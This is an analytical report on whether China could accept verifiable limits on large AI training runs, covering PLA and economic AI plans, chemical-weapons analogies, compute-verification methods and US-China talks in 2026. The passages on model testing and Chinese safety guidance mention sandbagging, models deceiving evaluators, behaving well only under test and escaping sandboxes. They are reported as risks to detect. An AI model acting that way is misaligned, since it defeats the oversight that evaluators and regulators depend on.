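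Some in the PLA have doubts about AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a review by the American research organization RAND of more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers linked to the PLA, found wide agreement that AI should speed up the steps from spotting a target to hitting it. It also found that many decision-makers were beginning to see that fitting AI into existing forces would be hard and could give an enemy new weaknesses to attack. Wang Ronghui, a Chinese military scholar, argues that winning still takes human initiative and creativity, according to the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026). The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* refers to a "distrustful general staff".

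On this evidence, the PLA could probably fight a war now without its newest AI tools. But a government deciding whether to accept lasting limits on AI would think about the army it wants in 2035, and Xi wants that army to use AI throughout.

### What Beijing wants from AI in the economy

The government's main programme, AI Plus, dates from August 2025. It aims to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

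| Year | Goal |
|---|---|
| 2027 | More than 70 per cent penetration of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) |
| 2030 | More than 90 per cent penetration of the same products |
| 2030 | An AI industry worth $100 billion, adding more than $1 trillion of value in other industries |
| 2030 | Core digital industries at 12.5 per cent of GDP, up from 10.5 per cent in 2024 |
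| 2035 | A "new stage" of intelligent economy and society |

The first goal comes from CSET's translation of the government's guideline. The 2035 goal and the 90 per cent target come from the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). The dollar figures come from RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, and the GDP share comes from China Briefing's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

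Some of these goals depend on AI more than others. Smart devices include phones and computers with AI features, so China could meet much of the 2027 target by selling new phones. Core digital industries also include much besides AI, such as telecommunications and software. The trillion-dollar goal is the most ambitious, since together with the industry itself it would equal more than 5 per cent of China's present GDP of just over 140 trillion yuan.

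*Forum* (2026) is a collection of expert comments from DigiChina, a Stanford University project. In it, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in China's new five-year plan, compared with six in the previous one. Paul Triolo, another contributor, thinks AI has become the organizing idea for a broad industrial transformation, but Ben Murphy of CSET says the plan has many aspirations and few specifics.

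Investment and computing power are growing in line with the plan. Global Times' *China's generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026) reports that investors made 1,255 AI deals in China in the first half of 2026, worth about 250 billion yuan (roughly $35 billion). That was 78 per cent of the number of deals in all of 2025 but 182 per cent of their value, so the average deal had more than doubled in size. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026) reports that AI computing capacity grew by 177 per cent in the year to June. China had also put into service its first cluster of 100,000 AI chips built entirely with Chinese technology. A year earlier, RAND had counted fewer than ten models trained on chips from Huawei, China's leading supplier.

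More than half of China's population now uses generative AI. The number of users rose from 602 million at the end of 2025 to over 700 million six months later, according to *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (The Straits Times, 2026). About 76 per cent of users ask it questions, while only a third use it for work summaries, minutes or slides. These figures, which come from a government-run internet research centre, count users rather than output, so they don't show how much China's factories depend on AI.

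China's economy therefore seems to be in the same position as its army. It could cope without AI today, but the government is counting on AI for much of the country's future growth.

### Why China has no AI stockpile to declare

A country with chemical weapons could list its depots, let inspectors count the shells, and then destroy them with little effect on its civilian chemical industry, because sarin shells have no civilian use. Military and civilian AI can't be separated this way, because the army can use the same models, chips and suppliers as everyone else.

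Many leading Chinese developers let anyone download their AI models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that largely make it up. A bank could use a published model to answer customers, and a military staff could use an identical copy to summarize intelligence reports. Only the data and the software around the model would differ. The Pentagon's 2025 report to Congress lists some military uses of such models, including writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and producing propaganda, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). Civilian programmers, managers and advertisers use models for much the same tasks.

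Chips are equally flexible, since a data centre can use the same ones to train a medical model and run a war game on the same day. Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA uses Chinese language models trained on American chips, so chips bought for commercial work have already helped the army.

Companies and universities also connect the army and the economy. According to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, state-owned defence firms still lead in selling AI to the PLA, but newer private suppliers play a substantial part. Some research institutions with no well-documented defence links also win military contracts.

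The government encourages this overlap. In the five-year plan it promises to improve how the army adopts advanced civilian technology. It also wants all major infrastructure, which could well include the largest data centres, to meet defence requirements.

Chemicals such as phosgene also have both civilian and military uses, but they get used up, so inspectors can check a plant's records for missing tonnes. A model isn't used up, so a company's records could account for every customer query without showing that someone had copied the weights for the army.

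Some military AI is easier to separate from civilian AI. China could in principle declare its GJ-11 drones, or agree not to let software launch nuclear weapons. But such an agreement would not cover the general-purpose models that worry people most, and checking it would require inspecting the army directly.

The United States could not declare a separate AI stockpile either. In December 2025 the Pentagon gave its staff access to a version of Google's Gemini models and announced that it would add models from Elon Musk's xAI. American companies sell closely related products to the public, so a treaty that divided military AI from civilian AI would be as awkward for the United States as for China.

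### How far behind China is, and why it matters

The best Chinese models still trail the best American ones. RAND judged in June 2025 that China would probably remain "at least a close second", and Pentagon officials wrote in December 2025 that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap during 2024. These are broad judgements about a field that changes within months, and the size of the gap depends on which abilities one tests.

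The popularity of Chinese AI models can be a misleading guide to how capable they are. Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reports that the top six models on one global usage ranking were all Chinese. Chinese models are often cheap and open, so many people choose them for everyday work even when a stronger American model exists.

A country that is behind has reason to fear that limits will keep it behind. Whether they would depends on how the limits work. If the largest American training run uses 10 units of computing power, the largest Chinese run uses 4, and both double every year, China is about 16 months behind.

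If both countries froze their training runs at today's size, China would stay at 4 units and the United States at 10. If they instead agreed to double every two years, the ratio would stay the same, and China would need about 32 months to reach the size at which the United States started. A ceiling of 20 units for everyone would eventually close the gap, because the United States would reach it after one year and China after more than two.

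A ceiling could therefore suit China better than no agreement, provided it was high enough and the United States really stopped. China took a similar approach to nuclear weapons, asking the superpowers to cut their arsenals first and signing the test ban only after finishing its own last test.

The best-known American proposal would not offer China this advantage. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, but also for the United States to keep blocking chip sales to China and to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Beijing is likely to judge such a proposal by its effect on competition as well as on safety. Donald Trump is also concerned about competition, warning that regulation would help China overtake America.

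Being behind also worries China's security services. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that others could use American models to attack China's critical infrastructure, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). This fear could make China want limits on American developers, but it could equally make China unwilling to stop before its own models are as strong.

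### The case that limits would cost China little

Many observers think Beijing cares less about building the most capable model than about using AI widely. According to RAND, Americans talk of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, while the Chinese debate is about industry and growth. The Associated Press likewise describes American companies as pursuing the most advanced AI while China tries to spread cheaper, open models around the world.

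Chinese policy documents largely support this reading. The writer Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum that the government's annual work report for 2026 didn't mention AGI. The five-year plan did, but only as something to explore. Its wording is closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI" than to a machine that matches human intelligence.

If Costigan is right, a ban on a few enormous training runs would not affect most of China's programme. Hospitals, factories and schools could keep using existing models, and developers could still make smaller ones. Most of the projects in the PLA's public requests, such as tracking ships or recognizing faces, don't obviously need the largest models.

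If an agreement barred training runs above 10²⁷ operations, most of China's AI computing power would still be free for other work. China reported 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2026, or about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second. By a rough calculation, if chips achieve a third of their rated speed in practice, a 90-day run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy about 18 per cent of national capacity while it lasted, or about 4 per cent of what the chips could do in a year. Five such runs would use around a fifth of the annual total. Because developers run many experiments before a large training run and much of China's capacity sits in small, scattered data centres, the true share would be higher, but still less than half.

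There are three reasons to doubt that Beijing would easily accept such a ban. The first is that China's interest in AGI may be growing. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The government also intends to study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI developer DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI. Chorzempa points out that the plan frames AI as part of "fierce international competition", much as Washington does.

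American export controls have left Chinese companies short of advanced chips, which may also explain part of the emphasis on applications. Charles Sun of Yale argues in the forum that when computing power is scarce, it is rational to give models away and compete on efficiency. If the shortage is the main reason, China's priorities could change as its own chip production grows. A government might also refuse to give up by treaty an option it can't yet use.

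The third doubt is about how much applications depend on the most capable models. Beijing wants AI to speed up scientific research and agents to do complicated work. China could reach its 2030 targets under a ban if agents built on today's models are good enough, but if they need much larger models, the ban would hurt applications too.

The argument from applications is strong enough to reject the assumption that Beijing could not tolerate any limit on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). It is weaker evidence that China would accept one, because the same documents show the government trying to keep all its options open.

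### How far the contrast with chemical weapons holds

What China would give up depends heavily on what an agreement restricted.

| Restriction | Likely cost to the army | Likely cost to the economy |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on a few very large training runs | Small now, larger if the strongest models become important in cyber operations or planning | Small while companies can build on smaller models |
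| A ceiling on total computing power | Less capacity for simulation, sensing and command | A direct conflict with plans to spread AI everywhere |
| A ban on named military uses | The loss of systems it is now testing | Almost nothing |
| Inspections with no limit on AI itself | Less secrecy wherever civilian and military work share a site | Staff time and a risk to trade secrets |

AI's importance to China's economy is a weaker obstacle to inspections than it appears. The chemical industry also mattered to China's growth, but the government opened it to inspectors because the CWC barely restricted what companies could make and sell. An AI agreement that left companies equally free would be far easier for China to accept than one that capped the country's computing power.

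The military contrast is much sharper, because gas was a weapon of the past, while Chinese generals believe that AI will decide future wars. Any serious limit on AI would restrain a technology that the PLA is testing in almost every branch and that Xi told it to use more as recently as July 2026. The army's doubts about AI and the small scale of its public projects weaken this contrast but don't reverse it.

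A ban on a few very large training runs would therefore require more of China than the CWC does, but less than the nuclear limits it refuses to negotiate. China would have to give up a possible future advantage, but no weapon that its army relies on today. The sacrifice would grow quickly if checking the ban meant letting foreigners into data centres that the army also uses.

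## What would AI inspectors need to see?

Inspectors checking a limit on AI training would need to know how many chips a country has, where they are and what they are calculating. They can count the chips in a data centre by visiting it. But as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out, a person standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

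On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western AI experts together, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has several Chinese co-authors. The paper proposes turning broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, and divides the methods of checking into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based ones. The main proposals fit this division if oversight means people visiting sites, reading records and testing models, proof means calculations that support a developer's claim without revealing the data behind it, and infrastructure means equipment in or around the chips.

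| Check | Approach | What it could show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits and chip counts | Oversight | How many chips a declared site has, and of what type | Usable now |
| Training records | Oversight | What a developer says it ran | Usable now, but weak without other checks |
| Tests of models | Oversight | Some of what a model can do | Usable now, but inconclusive |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Infrastructure | Where new chips go | Feasible, but needs the chipmakers' cooperation |
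| Network taps and power sensors | Infrastructure | Whether activity matches the declared work | Small pilots |
| Confidential computing | Proof | That a particular program ran on private data | On the market, for less sensitive work |
| Re-running part of the work | Proof | Whether records match the real calculation | Small pilots |
| Proofs that withstand a hostile state | Proof | That a whole data centre complies | Research |

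Washington and Beijing have not agreed to use any of these on each other. Their AI arrangements of September 2026 include no verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes.

### Visits, records and tests

Site visits are the most familiar method. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors and six included challenge inspections. Inspectors would walk through a data centre, compare the racks with a declared list and read the serial numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates such visits as established but invasive. Video walkthroughs, in which a remote auditor tells staff where to point the camera, are somewhat less intrusive and nearly as well established.

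Visits are also slow and need many people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes them as usable today but notes that they cannot provide continuous monitoring. A team could count 100,000 chips one day and not know what they were used for the next. The strictest level of AI audit in the literature combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, but the researchers who defined it said it was not yet feasible.

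To learn what the chips did, inspectors could ask for records of training runs, including the code, the data and the amount of computing power used. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that they could also examine the training data itself. If an agreement limited the use of AI-written text in training, for example, inspectors could run software that detects such text. But a developer can leave a forbidden run out of its records. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a paper for its advisers, says more generally that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

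Inspectors could test the finished model instead, for instance by asking it to write attack code. Success would show that the model has this ability, but failure may mean only that the inspectors asked badly or that the developer trained the model to fail, which researchers call sandbagging. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists sandbagging among the open problems of model testing. Looking inside the model does not yet settle what it can do either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts the physical measurements behind nuclear treaties with the tools for interpreting AI models, which do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

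An inspectorate would also struggle to hire. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Tracking chips and watching data centres

Chips are the easiest part of AI to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Koopmanschap and Barten write that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They think tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre would be technically sufficient today, as long as any factory that couldn't be tracked stopped production.

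Inspectors would need access to China's chip industry, or China would have to stop the production lines they could not see. Either would be hard for China to accept, because the industry is its main way around American export controls.

Tracking new chips would not find the ones already installed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying their owners. It located the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the world total, though it had looked only for large sites.

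Once inspectors know where the chips are, they could use equipment to monitor them between visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks on the chips, the equipment around them and the people who work there. The checks include devices that copy network traffic, sensors that measure electricity use and programmes that protect whistleblowers.

Arms control inspectors have checked what leaves a site without needing to know everything that happens inside. Under a 1987 missile treaty, about thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked that trucks leaving it did not carry a banned missile. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies a similar idea to data. A device on the connection between a computing cluster and the outside world records a fingerprint of everything that passes,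 which is a short code calculated from the data. Any later change to the data would produce a different code, so a developer could not secretly rewrite its records.

### Proofs that reveal less

Cryptographers have developed ways to run a program on private data and convince an outsider that the result is genuine. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, argues that the United States and China could use these methods to check each other without revealing secrets. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*.

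Nvidia's H100 and later chips already support confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts the data it is working on and issues a certificate showing which program it ran. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this adequate, at limited scale, for calculations that are not very sensitive. Protecting the most sensitive ones would take serious investment in data-centre security.

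A certificate is also only as trustworthy as the chip that issues it. Chinese officials would have reason to doubt one from an American chip, and Americans would doubt one from a Huawei chip. Some researchers are therefore trying to make verification work without a chip that both sides trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that combines network taps with strict controls on what information can leave the site.

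Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both governments have examined and that can process secret data without releasing it. It could work with the fingerprints roughly as follows. The tap would store fingerprints of the cluster's traffic while the developer keeps the data. Later, the checkers would pick a few pieces of work at random. The developer would send their programs and data to the shared centre, which would rerun them and report only whether the results match the fingerprints.

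Random checks of this kind can detect cheating from a small sample. Suppose a company says that its chips only answer customers' questions, but secretly uses them a tenth of the time to train a new model. Each randomly chosen piece of work has a 90 per cent chance of matching the company's account. The chance that 44 such pieces all match is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1 per cent, so re-running 44 pieces would expose the company about 99 times out of 100. This assumes that every piece of work leaves a fingerprint and that the shared centre can reproduce the work closely enough to tell a true result from a false one.

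Companies are now testing these assumptions. In 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* still listed tamper-proof, privacy-preserving hardware as future research. By 2026, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* described a pilot system that re-runs work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo builds this equipment, so it has an interest in its success. A rack holds only a few dozen such chips, thousands of times fewer than the largest training runs use. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such checks and publishes what it finds, including failures.

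### Declaring a run of 10²⁷ operations

Suppose the United States and China agreed that each would declare any training run above 10²⁷ operations in advance and let the other monitor it. An H100 achieves roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run at the threshold would therefore take about 29 million chip-days, or 100,000 chips for about 290 days.

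At a declared site, inspectors could count the 100,000 chips and compare the electricity use with the declared schedule. They could also account for chip time as OPCW inspectors account for chemicals, because chip time, unlike a model, gets used up. If the site's records explained only 20 million of its 29 million chip-days, the missing 9 million would be enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If network taps and re-runs worked at this scale, they could show whether the records for the other 20 million were genuine.

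Finding an undeclared run is harder. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, according to research that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Ten megawatts supplies roughly 10,000 H100s. If the threshold for declaring a run were lower, a cheat could use smaller buildings.

| Threshold (operations) | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in 290 days | Approximate power |
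|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 29 million | 100,000 | 100 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 1,000 | 1 megawatt |

A single hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations, so inspectors could tolerate some uncertainty about sites of that size. But a government could divide the run among 20 buildings with 5,000 chips each, half the size that satellites reliably detect. Harack and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train across many sites with little loss of efficiency, to test whether their proposals would still work.

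The 100,000 chips needed for the run would be about 9 per cent of those Epoch attributed to China, so inspectors would need a very accurate national total. The public figures are not close to that accurate. China's reported capacity of 2,185 exaflops in June 2026 would equal about 2.2 million H100s at their peak speed. That is nearly twice Epoch's count, and the gap is ten times what the run would need. The two figures may measure different things, and China's capacity is growing fast, so the gap is not a sign of concealment.

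A developer could also stay below the threshold without hiding anything. It could stop a run at 9 × 10²⁶ operations and resume training the same model later, unless the agreement added up all training on one model. It could rent chips in a third country. If better methods halved the computing power a model needed, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would produce the same result, and the developer would not have to declare it. Newer models can gain abilities by using more computing power on each answer, with no new training run.

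The largest known Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, one-fiftieth of the threshold, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). China would therefore have nothing to declare at first, but it would still have to convince the United States that no run above the threshold was under way anywhere in the country. Inspectors would have to look at all of China's large data centres to be confident of that.

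### Why a chemical sample is simpler

Inspectors who find sarin in a sample have little reason to accept a civilian explanation. Managed access relies on tests like this, which need not reveal much else about the site. The closest AI equivalent would be a device that reported whether a cluster was carrying out an undeclared training run and recorded nothing else. The fingerprint and re-run systems are attempts to build such a device.

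Even a perfect device would give inspectors only part of what they need. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that chemical inspectors check whether a substance is present, while AI inspectors might have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. One training run of 10²⁷ operations could produce a model that predicts the weather, and another of the same size could produce one that hacks into power stations. A rule based on computing power treats both runs the same, which makes inspection easier because inspectors don't have to judge capabilities, but it also covers harmless projects.

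Chemistry also changes slowly, and the CWC's inspection rules from the 1990s still largely work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI rules, however, to need constant revision because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

### What inspectors would learn about China

An AI inspection could expose more than the trade secrets that chemical companies worry about. The most obvious risk is theft of the model weights, though this matters less for the many Chinese developers that publish theirs. ChinaTalk notes that these developers usually keep their training data and code private. Inspectors who studied a training run closely would see both.

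China may be just as sensitive about its chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's and describes Chinese developers as dependent on American chips. An honest inventory would show the United States the size of its lead. Serial numbers might also show which restricted chips had reached China and through whom. The methods for checking AI agreements overlap heavily with those for enforcing export controls, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* presents export enforcement as a chance to test tools for later agreements. Beijing could reasonably worry that tools for checking an AI agreement would also be used to enforce export controls.

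Commercial data centres can also serve military customers. An inspector who saw which organizations used a cluster, or which parts of it were off limits to visitors, could learn where the PLA does its computing. The United States would face the same risk from inspections of its own data centres.

While researchers were designing ways to inspect AI, Beijing was considering tighter control over what AI technology could leave the country. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that officials were weighing limits on the export of model weights, training data and chip designs (The Business Times, *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, 2026). Officials had also discussed making the unauthorized disclosure of AI technology an offence under national security law, according to Reuters (Mint, *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*).

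On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reported. Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods of large models, including any trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A temporary duty to register such exports took effect the same day. The rules were still a draft on 20 November, after the comment period had closed, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), which also lists a proposed ban on exporting high-performance AI agents used in defence or core government systems.

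These rules don't mention inspections, and a treaty could exempt inspectors from them. But they show which information the government wants to keep inside the country, and a thorough inspection would reveal much the same information. If disclosure became a security offence, engineers would also have good reason not to talk to inspectors, which would undermine the interviews and whistleblower schemes in many proposals.

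The draft might still help inspectors, because to enforce a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Chinese officials would have to find out how much computing power each large model had used, and a declaration would need the same number. The controls would also exclude open-source technology already in the public domain, so Beijing is not trying to keep everything about its models secret.

### Does more assurance always cost more secrecy?

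In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) uses this case to argue that AI verification faces a vicious circle.

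His argument starts from the fact that the same information can often both show compliance and reveal military secrets. To check a training run, a monitor may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. This information also shows how quickly a country can mobilize computing power and where its weak points are. A government that fears revealing this will limit access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then demand stronger proof, which requires more access and increases the first government's fear.

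The AI tools that make it easier to detect a hidden training run also make it easier to infer secrets from harmless-looking reports. A series of monthly totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and an adversary could store the data and analyse it again years later with better tools. Daley concludes that a more capable monitor can sometimes make an agreement harder to reach.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They think that rules for data centres can't be verified today but could be after a few years of intense work, even though they assume that armies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover it. Amodo also says that its tools would let outsiders check a few narrow claims without the developer sharing its weights or data.

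The optimists have the better argument about declared sites. If a shared data centre reports only that 44 pieces of work matched their fingerprints, the inspectors never see the model. Chip totals and the timing of the work would still leak, but some of that information may be less valuable than governments think. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest article on the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that leading companies in both countries probably already understand the industry's general technical trends. That argument doesn't extend to the number of chips at a particular military site.

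Daley's warning is harder to answer for undeclared sites, because cryptography can't prove anything about a computer that nobody has connected to the system. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly find that the search for hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as the threshold falls. If satellites or informants pointed to a suspicious building, inspectors would have to go inside. The host might say that it was a military data centre running permitted work, but proving that would mean letting foreigners examine military computers, and refusing would make the host look guilty.

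Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual power use or chip shipments should automatically trigger a visit, so that no government has to accuse another. This would solve the political problem that has left the CWC's challenge inspections unused, but every false alarm could send inspectors to a sensitive site.

Inspectors need less access when an agreement covers only very large training runs. They can leave small buildings alone if they are looking for runs that need 100,000 chips, but not if they are looking for runs that need 1,000. The most ambitious plans require the most access. For example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both large training runs and dangerous research.

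Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. Monitoring systems should separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected and kept. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six limited tasks, but thinks nobody has shown these methods would work against a hostile state.

Daley also wants both countries to test the equipment together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban. Daley thinks that would take too long for AI, so he suggests short rounds of tests that could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial projects.

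## What has China said and agreed to on checking AI?

The United States and China did not agree in 2026 to joint tests of this kind or to inspections. China has accepted talks with the United States on AI risks, a channel for reporting serious incidents and, by the American account, a principle that humans should take part in major military decisions. Neither country could usually tell whether the other had broken these promises. China's own regulators, however, already have the legal power to inspect some AI companies.

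### What Chinese regulators can inspect at home

China's binding Interim Measures for Generative AI Services let regulators inspect a company's algorithms, the data it used to train a model, and how workers labelled that data. Some companies must also undergo a security assessment and file with the government before they launch a product. After the launch, they must control its content, protect users and label what the AI produces.

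These duties depend on whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, as Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express. A firm with a popular chatbot may therefore have to show regulators how it trained the underlying model, while a firm that trains a model only for its own researchers or the army seems to have no such duty. Companies that publish a model's weights may not have one either, because it is unclear whether publishing weights counts as serving the public.

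Under the chemical rules, a plant that handles enough of a listed chemical is open to inspection even if it sells none of it. A treaty on large training runs would have to work the same way, since other governments would worry most about a model that its developer kept secret.

China's newest safety guidance addresses some of the dangers of models still in development. In version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, the national standards committee TC260 lists the risks of models improving themselves, deceiving their evaluators or breaking out of test environments, and recommends that developers validate safety during training. But developers have no legal duty to follow the framework, and it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to monitor a model during training.

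This gap is more serious because models may be deceptive. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a developer's own safety report may be wrong even if the developer is honest. Partly in response to such problems, Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators have the same access as a laboratory's employees, with checkpoints that take effect once a model shows specified dangerous abilities. American regulations don't require this either.

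The Chinese government is still adding to its rules. On 1 September its cyberspace regulator called for vigilance about advanced models that bypass sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. In July TC260 published a guide to deploying AI agents securely, and on 18 September it began consulting on a guide to developing them. Neither guide is a mandatory standard. China has no comprehensive AI law, but Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. If the law gave regulators access to models that companies never release, it would fill the largest gap in the current rules.

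China would also need an agency to do the checking. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight Chinese bodies with a stake in frontier AI, including the cyberspace regulator and the PLA, and finds that none is clearly in charge of judging the risks. Authority lies mostly with officials who can't test models rather than with the people who know how. The ministry that runs the chemical declarations also has a role in AI, so China could probably set up a similar arrangement for AI if its leaders wanted to.

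### What China proposes to other countries

China wants the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI, and has also set up its own body. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan, the Associated Press reported. In September Xi called on the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, to speed up work on a global framework for governing AI and to create an open-source AI community.

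On 25 November China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, backed multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that they also agreed to hold talks on arms control, disarmament and nuclear non-proliferation.

None of these proposals, as the press has described them, includes a way to check compliance. News reports can leave out such details, but China tends to ask openly for verification when it wants it, as it does for the Biological Weapons Convention. It has made no comparably prominent demand about AI.

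China's preference for the UN could still make AI inspections easier for it to accept one day. Chinese officials would probably rather admit inspectors from an international body than from the US government, and they have worked with the OPCW for nearly thirty years. But they have resisted giving the OPCW more power to assign blame, so they would probably want an AI inspectorate to have a narrow mandate.

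Chinese scholars have been more specific about what cooperation would involve. Liu Chong, at a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, argues that the two countries can cooperate on AI safety without sharing model parameters (weights). His condition would rule out handing a secret model to foreign testers, but not counting chips or re-running a few pieces of work in a shared data centre, since neither gives inspectors the weights. That does not mean he endorses either method. His view matters because the ministry would have a strong say in whether foreigners could enter a Chinese data centre, and he treats the weights as a limit on cooperation rather than a reason to refuse it.

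Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, also thinks cooperation can go ahead without trust. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao argued for practical steps alongside competition and called it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

Before Xi's September visit to Washington, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, took a harder line, saying that substantive discussions could begin only after the United States had shown that its safety rules worked on its own companies. Chinese officials used the same argument about nuclear weapons in the 1980s. The demand is not unreasonable, because most of the strongest models are American, but it also gives Beijing a reason to delay its own commitments.

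### What China and the United States agreed in 2026

China and the United States first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president.

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but Washington did not publish a matching statement at the time. Over the summer China sought technical talks rather than political ones, according to Quartz (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state groups.

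Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in September. It took place during trade negotiations in the United States, and China's Commerce Ministry described it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

At the Washington summit that followed, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. Neither quoted passage mentions monitoring, inspections or penalties. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

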